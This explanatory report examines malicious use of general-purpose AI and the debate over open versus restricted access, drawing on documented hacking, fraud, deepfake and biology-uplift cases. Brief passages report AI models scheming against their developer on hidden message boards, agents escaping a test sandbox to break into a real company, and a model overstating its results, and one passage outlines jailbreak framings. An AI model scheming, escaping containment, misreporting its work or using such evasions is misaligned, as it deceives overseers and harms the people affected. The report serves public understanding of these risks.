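# AI in the wrong hands: how serious the risk of misuse is, and whether to widen or restrict access to powerful AI

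## What does it mean for AI to fall into the wrong hands?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of work. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without a person guiding each step. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Most uses of them are harmless, but a model that can repair a program can usually write a malicious one too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, treats malicious use as one of three broad classes of risk from such systems, along with malfunctions and wider disruption to society. How widely companies should share their best models depends a good deal on how serious one thinks that risk is.

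### Misuse and its neighbours

Misuse is harm that a person or group causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. For example, a fraudster might have a model write ten thousand convincing fake bank letters. The model may be working as its developer intended, since the bad intent comes from the user. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by who or what is mainly responsible, and classes misuse as the danger for which humans are.

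In an accident, nobody intends harm, as when a driverless car misjudges a junction and crashes. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people who run it, and it doesn't require a malicious user. In August 2026, the technology newsletter Platformer pointed to revelations that models at the American AI company OpenAI had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the graver case of systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Concentration of power means that a few companies, officials or states gain control over others because they hold AI that the others lack. A firm that used a far better model to drive every rival out of business would be an example, even if it broke no laws.

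These categories overlap, as Grey and Segerie acknowledge, citing an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single heading. An official who uses AI surveillance against political opponents, for example, is both misusing the technology and concentrating power. The distinctions are still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Checking customers' identities will stop some fraudsters but won't stop a model from disobeying its developer. Restricting access to a model to keep it from fraudsters also leaves more power with whoever controls that access.

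### The malicious actors

A malicious actor is anyone who misuses AI in this sense, from a bored teenager to an intelligence service. RAND, an American research organisation, has a useful scale of the resources such people can put into an operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it from an earlier RAND study of how AI companies can guard their models against theft. The scale grades single operations, so a rich organisation can appear low on it when it puts in little effort. In the table below, the right-hand column follows RAND. The middle column gives the usual aims of each kind of actor, which are not part of the scale.

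| Malicious actor | Usual aims | What one operation can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, or someone with a grudge | Notoriety, revenge | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| Professional criminal working alone | Money | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | Money, through fraud, extortion or theft | About ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
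| Well-resourced terrorist group | Deaths, fear, attention for a cause | The same range as a crime syndicate |
| Insider, such as a disgruntled employee | Money, revenge or conviction; sometimes the insider acts under threat | Far less money and skill, but access to the organisation's secrets |
| Hostile state | Secrets, sabotage, influence abroad | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million; for a handful of top priorities, 1,000 people for years and up to $1 billion |

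RAND's figures cover hacking, spying and theft. A group trying to make a biological weapon would also need things such as materials and laboratory skill, so the dollar amounts do not apply directly to that case.

Grey and Segerie write that one motivated person with AI help could do what used to take a team of experts and a large budget. In the table's terms, someone with $1,000 and a few days might begin to work like a crime syndicate. States already employ experts, so the people near the top of the table would probably gain the most ability, though this is far from certain. There are many of them, and a lack of skill has so far held them back.

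### The ladder of access

What a malicious actor can do with a model depends on what kind of access they have. Anyone with enough computing power and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it themselves. Everyone else has to go through someone who is running it. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models released with their weights, training data and code, without any restrictions. Four of these levels matter most for misuse.

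At the most restricted level of access, the developer keeps the model inside its own laboratory. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave an example in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Only the developer can monitor how such a model is used and refuse requests, and there are no released copies to recall. Insiders could still misuse the model, and thieves could steal it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a leading model's weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. Outsiders also cannot easily check what a company does with a model that only its staff can use.

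One step down, the developer offers the model only to vetted users, people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic does this with its Mythos models. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's page for the latest of them, security teams and life scientists must apply through verification programmes, and by default Anthropic keeps records of their use for 30 days to look for abuse. Some security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing may keep it for now, so monitoring is incomplete. The developer can reject applicants, cut customers off later, or withdraw the whole model. In the summer of 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend an earlier version, Mythos 5, which it then restored to a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

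Next is the hosted model for the general public, which runs on the developer's or a provider's computers and which users reach through a website, an app or their own software. The developer relies on safeguards, measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests: training the model to refuse, filtering what goes in and comes out, and closing abusers' accounts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as a single underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, the public version. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block most biology research and work such as writing code to exploit a software flaw, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model instead. The filters also block some requests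 from honest users. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before.

The standard way around such safeguards is a jailbreak, a request worded to evade them. Somebody might present a forbidden question as a scene in a novel, or split it into parts that each look harmless. Bengio and colleagues found that jailbreaks had become harder but still sometimes worked. But jailbreaking a hosted model leaves traces, so the provider may notice the pattern, ban the account and fix the weakness for every user at once.

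With an open-weight model, the developer gives all of that up. Anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and alter it. (Many people call such models open source, but most developers hold back the training data and code, and some attach conditions to use.) Users gain a great deal from this. Hospitals can keep patients' records on their own machines, researchers can study how the model works internally, and people with little money can adapt it to a minority language that no large company serves. But the developer cannot see what anyone does with the model, and a person with modest skill can train the safeguards away. Well-meaning users sometimes do so without noticing. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes research in which harmless-looking adjustments weakened a model's safety training. The developer also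 cannot recall the model. Websites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a safer version.

So a developer can restrict access to a model again after every step except the last, the release of its weights. In practice, access to models or their capabilities tends to widen. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts how Anthropic first thought a Mythos model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and gave only a handful of organisations access, then released a public version less than three months later. Other developers' open-weight models take longer to match the best hosted models on a given ability, a delay called the capability lag.

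### What a model adds

A model that can answer a dangerous question is not necessarily dangerous, since a library might answer it as well. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better someone does a harmful task with an AI model than with the other tools they have. Testing harmful tasks directly is awkward, so developers often test related ones. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes such an exercise from Anthropic's safety tests, in which one group of participants worked on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for a weaker model, Opus 5.5. Of the 16 bacteriophage participants, 13 thought the task impossible within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. These figures suggest large uplift, but no submission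 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders' estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that worked without the model.

Marginal risk applies the same idea to society as a whole. It is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. If three similar models are already free to download, a fourth adds little. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it works poorly for a long series because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, small additions compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each new release raises the yearly chance of some attack by 5% of its previous level. After ten releases, none of them alarming on its own, the chance has risen by 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63.

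Defenders also gain uplift from AI. The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. A model that finds software flaws helps both, and which of them gains more may depend on factors outside the model, such as the patch gap, the time between the discovery or repair of a flaw and users installing the repair.

### Two responses and a good deal of middle ground

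One response is to spread powerful AI as widely as possible. Its best-known advocate is Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that wide access makes everyone safer because people and institutions with competing interests check one another, and that the real danger is a monopoly. On this view, the well-meaning majority will use AI to repair weak systems and find cures faster than a minority can do damage, as long as the authorities who restrain criminals keep more resources than the criminals do.

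The other response is to give the most dangerous capabilities only to people who have shown they can be trusted with them, and to give everyone else a version with safeguards. Its supporters argue that some attacks need to succeed only once to do harm that a million well-behaved users cannot undo. Anthropic takes roughly this position. It warned in its June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that without safeguards people could misuse the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage.

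Many people hold a mixture of the two views, and the two companies differ less than their slogans suggest. Zuckerberg wants laboratories to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, would limit the physical production and distribution of harmful materials, and would give the government early access to new models. Anthropic sells the public the same underlying model that it gives to vetted users. CFG rejects the choice between open and closed, and would let developers open a model only as far as they can demonstrate that it is safe. Others focus on resilience, which is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks, whichever AI the attacker has. Some people think the debate starts from the wrong question. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling on governments to facilitate a pause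 in advanced AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Consumer discernment can mean an ordinary user's ability to choose trustworthy AI products or their ability to recognise deception made with AI, such as a cloned voice on the telephone or a faked video of a politician. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. Zuckerberg relies on the first when he predicts that people will not adopt AI agents, programs that act on their behalf, unless they trust them. Choosing products carefully puts pressure on companies that want customers, but hardly any on a fraudster, who will look for whichever model refuses least. Recognising deception can protect a victim no matter which model the fraudster chose.

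Whether someone favors widening or restricting access depends on a few questions of fact and one of trust. If misuse mostly means more fraud and stolen data, societies have long experience of living with both, and strict limits on access look excessive. If it could do harm on the scale that Grey and Segerie call catastrophic, affecting about a tenth of the world's population, then even a small chance of it is a strong argument for limits. It also matters whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, since that determines whether wider access makes people safer or adds to the danger. Restrictions are worthwhile only if they keep working despite jailbreaks, theft and new open-weight releases. If they do work, some company or government has to decide who gets access, which people who fear concentrated power regard as a danger in itself.

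## What harm have malicious users done with AI so far?

In the recorded cases, malicious users have mostly used AI to steal data and money and to deceive or humiliate people. Governments have also used it to watch their critics. The evidence is uneven. AI companies can see much of what their users do, but they choose which cases to publish. Victims know what they lost but often can't tell how the attacker worked.

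### What the AI companies have caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. People picked the targets and approved the main decisions, such as what to steal, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

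Critics objected that outsiders could not verify any of this. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, quoted the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who complained that existing tools could already do what the report described and that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Toby Murray, in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, also noted that the report lacked them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit established companies, were playing him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

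LeCun's charge is about motive and doesn't show that the facts are wrong. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because Anthropic is the only source for the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic concedes that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, but says the operation was new in how little human labour it needed.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, and few let a model carry it out. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. This pattern may be changing, as the share of accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.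 They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and their score measures how worrying an account's behaviour is, not whether an attack succeeded.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, propaganda and biological misuse. Anthropic calls these its most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever a security product recognised the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer detected it. The group stole the software behind a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Criminals with suspected ties to ShinyHunters,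 a gang known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A lone French-speaking activist copied about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and some of them revealed people's political opinions.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) summarizes the company's conclusion that state hackers have lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals. The activist comes closest to being an example, though it is hard to know how skilled this person was at the start. The evidence is somewhat better than in 2025, because Anthropic published indicators of compromise for many of these cases and Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July.

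Some malicious users worked for governments. Anthropic found that in Mali, a user who was probably an independent consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the user's request, the tool that writes a dossier on any phone number did not require a warrant. The platform ran on local models, so closing the user's account could not shut it down. An Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. In China, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest but complied when the user rephrased the request, and produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Crime statistics seldom include this kind of harm because the state commits it.

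### Black October

Some security experts called October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious attacks and software flaws came to light that month, according to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. An emergency fix to PHP, the programming language behind most websites, added to the alarm. AI's involvement is confirmed in some of the month's attacks but only a guess in others.

The best evidence concerns a Chinese-speaking criminal whose AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen exposed installations of Cairn, an open-source platform for running AI agents, and quietly watched criminals use them. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries Reuters' account, reports that this criminal did little and gave instructions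 of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. From 25 September the agents tried more than 1,200 sites, and a successful break-in typically took them about 23 hours. Fagerland put the AI bill at roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in.

AI's role in that campaign is confirmed, because Fagerland watched it happen and Reuters identified victims from the same records. The damage is much less clear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere, which makes farm equipment, saw no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information.

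Many of the other attacks involved ARTEX, another open-source system of AI agents, which can work with any AI model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which security staff look for weak points by attacking a system with its owner's permission. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that the developer disowned the criminal uses and shut the project down, but thousands of copies remained in circulation.

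Microsoft and Amazon have both confirmed that attackers use ARTEX. Microsoft named several Chinese and North Korean state groups. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) reports that one of them, Storm-0940, made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute against the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. Most of the targeting failed, but Microsoft said the group had gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations", without giving a number. Amazon's evidence is unusually direct. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that agents running ARTEX contacted Amazon's decoy systems and sent them records of their own campaigns. TechRadar says only that attackers "apparently" used ARTEX in recent thefts from three US intelligence agencies, so AI's role there is reported but not confirmed.

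AI is also reported, on fairly strong evidence, to have been used in cyberattacks on South Korean financial firms. By mid-October the financial regulator had counted 16 firms hit and 100,000 records exposed, according to Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The American security company CrowdStrike says the attacker used ARTEX and several AI models, including ones from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. Officials were more careful. The regulator's chairman said he could not rule out AI, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*. Two days later the country's president said that "signs have emerged" of its use, according to The Business Times' *South Korea investigates possible use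 of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026). In mid-October the regulator still described the use of AI agents as suspected. The attacker avoided the banks' core systems and targeted less protected ones, such as those that support sales. The chairman saw no sign that information criminals could use directly for payments had leaked, but he warned that the leak could help them deceive customers by phone or text.

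Japan lost far more data, but the evidence linking the attacks to AI is weaker. The car-sharing service Times Car reported a breach affecting about 6.6 million accounts, potentially including pictures of driving licences, according to NDTV Profit's *Millions Of Records, Dozens Of Companies* (2026). The head of a ruling-party committee declared the "state of emergency in cyber space" that made headlines, according to ITPro's *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (2026). Japan's computer emergency response centre found that attackers had used AI tools in some of the attacks to scan for known weaknesses. But UA.News' *Japan has declared a state of emergency in cyberspace*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that nobody had yet established a direct link between AI and the wave of attacks as a whole. AI's role in the largest thefts is also unproven.

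By far the biggest loss of the month came on 29 October, when thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor but did not establish how it got in, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026). The claim that AI played a part in the theft is a guess. In The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026), an investigator at TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, infers from the group's new techniques that it makes ample use of AI. Other analysts pointed to the thousands of rapid transactions that followed the theft, but ordinary software can produce those. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, quote a security executive, Joshua Saxe, who thinks North Korea had hackers capable of this before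 AI. The sceptics' case seems stronger, since North Korean hackers had already stolen $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

There is even less evidence that AI was used in the attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. The Center for AI Safety found plenty of speculation about AI but no public confirmation. Researchers have shown that AI could help with such an attack, but not that it helped with this one. Among that month's attacks, those with the clearest evidence of AI use have the least proven damage.

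### Fraud, impersonation and sexual deepfakes

Most victims of AI misuse probably encounter it as a scam or a fake image, and the statistics on these are even patchier. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million. That is about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that people reported losing to internet crime that year. The true share could be much higher, because victims usually can't tell whether a model wrote the message that fooled them. But some complaints may mention AI only because the scam was about AI, such as a fake investment in an AI company.

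In early 2024, Hong Kong police described how an employee of a multinational company had transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes, AI-made likenesses of real people, that impersonated the finance chief and other colleagues. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. Criminals have also used deepfakes against automated identity checks. Black Engineer reports that one of the ARTEX campaigns Amazon observed used live deepfakes to get past such checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

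Data theft and fraud make each other easier. After the breaches in Japan, the financial regulator urged banks to stop accepting driving licences from people opening accounts, UA.News reported. Some of the harm from October's attacks may therefore be recorded months later as fraud, in statistics that don't track whether hacking or AI was involved.

People need only an ordinary photograph to make a sexual deepfake, which can hurt the person in it even if nobody believes it is real. In February 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, estimated that someone had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year. The estimate is based on what children told researchers, so it can include cases that never reached the police. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child sexual abuse material,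 found 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. AI almost certainly contributed to this harm, since few of the people who make these images and videos could have produced them by hand.

### What would have happened without AI?

That question is much harder to answer for hacking and ordinary fraud, and a rising number of incidents doesn't settle it, as figures from Japan show. The security company Macnica counted 119 attacks in 2026 by 6 October, compared with 86 in all of 2025, according to ITPro. Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks* (2026) reported that a rival count by the Yomiuri newspaper and the security firm Trend Micro had already passed 500, compared with 473 in 2025 and 503 in 2024. With almost three months of the year left, the first count was up 38% on 2025 and the second only about 6%. Both point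 to a record year, but they differ widely on how steep the rise is, and neither separates out the attacks that involved AI.

Recorded attacks can also rise because there are more attackers who don't use AI, or because more attacks are reported. Companies that read about a wave of attacks may search their own systems harder and find older intrusions. Reports of child sexual abuse material call for similar caution. The main American clearing house for them received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025, up from about 67,000 in 2024. But the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found such material in data it collected for training models, so we can infer very little from the increase about how many people were using AI to make it.

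A third possibility is that people are finding more flaws. The Center for AI Safety cites Google research that found the monthly number of publicly disclosed software flaws doubled in 2026 because of AI. Defenders find many of these flaws, but each disclosure gives attackers something to exploit until users install the fix. AI can therefore contribute to attacks by people who don't use it.

Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* describes a study in which the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks. The models acted autonomously or nearly so in only five. Those five included lawful searches for flaws, and tests in which agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into real systems, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI company Hugging Face in July. Malicious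 users were therefore behind fewer than five of the autonomous cases. By contrast, Anthropic says that AI directly carried out or coordinated a majority of the operations in its September report. But Anthropic had picked out its most novel cases, and neither collection is a random sample of attacks.

The same study shows that criminals exaggerate too. Sellers on underground markets charged $60 to $700 for access to what they advertised as unrestricted hacking AI. The researchers examined leaked code from one such service and found an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pose as an unrestricted AI. It retold publicly available articles about security, and the advertised virus generator did not exist. Of more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had paid. Kommersant's account suggests that these customers were themselves defrauded, so counting them as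 newly armed hackers would overstate the threat.

Even where AI certainly took part, the harm might have happened without it. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) says the attackers probably got into the South Korean firms by reusing stolen passwords, which criminals were doing long before AI agents existed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, quoted in *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026), says that AI has not produced new attack paths, but that it adds computing power at speed and the ability to keep trying.

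Old attack techniques can do new harm if AI makes them cheap enough. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), the computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran says that agents can work day and night at a "fraction of the cost of human attackers". Suppose a small shop's customer records are worth $300 to a thief. Stealing them would not justify several days of skilled work, but it would justify $50 of computing. Masaki Hiraoka, a security executive quoted by UA.News, expects attackers to start targeting smaller services for this reason.

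This suggests asking whether anyone would have bothered to carry out each attack by hand. At 23 hours each, the 100 or so successful break-ins by the Chinese-speaking criminal's agents come to about 2,300 hours, more than a full working year for one person, not counting the 1,100 failures. Few criminals would have put in that much skilled labour to reach sites like SharkNinja's support pages, so most of those break-ins probably would not have happened without AI. A thief could, by contrast, justify almost any amount of human work for $6.3 billion.

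## Could AI help a small group cause mass casualties?

No known attacker has yet used AI to carry out a biological attack. In the largest laboratory experiment on the question, novices with AI were no more likely to finish a set of virus-making tasks than novices without it, but the experiment tested models from the summer of 2025, which are now badly out of date. Most recorded misuse of AI is fraud and theft. Many people who worry about misuse are still more concerned about mass killing, because a single engineered epidemic might kill more people than all other misuse of AI combined.

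### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known general statement of this worry. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one so far by luck, and we can't put a ball back once we have drawn it.

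Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which physicists in the 1930s found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. In the imaginary history, a government could close its physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method and some people would hide their materials. Before long, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

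Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

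A weapon can be harder to make than the glass-and-battery bomb and still meet this definition, if a single attack would be destructive enough to offset the difficulty. Bostrom's nearest real example is biology, where he imagines do-it-yourself tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions. AI is relevant to the argument because it might provide that training.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He writes that general protection against inventions of this kind would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He also cited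 a lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules designed around very unlikely extremes can turn out badly. He added that relying too much on governance has its own dangers.

The missing trend is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody could have predicted the glass-and-battery bomb from past data. But this also makes the hypothesis very hard to test against the past, and therefore a poor basis for surveillance of everyone on Earth. It is more useful as a description of what to look out for, namely a technology that is both very destructive and easy to use. Whether AI is turning biology into such a technology is a narrower question that researchers can study with experiments.

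### A few attackers among billions

An example with invented rates shows why so few people can matter so much. Suppose that one person in ten million wants to commit a mass killing. In a world of 8.3 billion, that is about 830 people. If one in a thousand of them could carry it out, we should expect about one successful attack, and if one in a hundred could, about eight. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is roughly 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the expected number of successes.

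| Share of the 830 able to carry out an attack | Share of those attacks that defenders stop | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 0.83 | 56% |
| 1 in 100 | None | 8.3 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.83 | 56% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.083 | 8% |

AI could increase the risk of mass casualties by raising the share of would-be killers who are able to act, even if it made no one more murderous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes much the same argument. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his fear that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions becomes easy, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

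Well-meaning users would outnumber the 830 by millions to one. That ratio is reassuring against fraud, where losses add up case by case and a bank that stops nine frauds in ten prevents most of the harm. But when a single success is catastrophic, stopping nine attacks in ten still leaves about one expected catastrophe, down from about eight. To cut the chance of any success to 1%, defenders would have to stop all but about one attack in 800. Having more defenders helps only as far as their work makes each attack more likely to fail or less deadly, for instance through earlier detection or faster vaccines.

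The conclusion depends heavily on the invented rates. If only one person in a billion had the wish, there would be about eight such people, and even at the higher success rate the chance that any of them would succeed would be about 8%. Real attempts also aren't independent, since a success may inspire imitators and a failure may put the police on alert.

### Tests on paper

Researchers can measure how much AI adds to ordinary people's abilities, though they can't survey would-be mass murderers. Most of the biology tests involve answering questions or writing plans.

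Such tests helped persuade the leading developers to add biological safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. One influential exam, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing failed experiments. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Anthropic also ran its own trials in which novices worked with its models, and the uplift it saw contributed to the stricter safety level it gave Claude Opus 4. The companies' decisions were precautionary and do not prove that the models provide dangerous uplift.

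Early uplift trials were also small, some with only eight to ten participants. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a larger trial using tasks done on computers. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people had studied science or engineering and could program. They were split between the two conditions and typically did one long task each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than the experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed.

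Those experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI, so the result doesn't mean that a novice with a chatbot knows more than a virologist with one. The novices also scored only 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half of what the best models scored alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. Still, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be put to harmful use, despite the models' safeguards.

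The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Some experts who have tested chatbots themselves were alarmed. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The chatbot's maker later added safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. But the fact that the information is public is only partly reassuring, because few novices could find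 and combine information scattered across hundreds of papers.

### Tests in the laboratory

Making anything in a laboratory takes a good plan and a lot of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. Examples include how to keep a sample free of contamination and how to tell at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Active Site, a non-profit research group in Massachusetts, ran a trial that tested whether AI could make up for a lack of this knowledge.

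For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks, from accurate pipetting to producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

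Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. For example, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The true figure could plausibly lie between 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, and 2.62.

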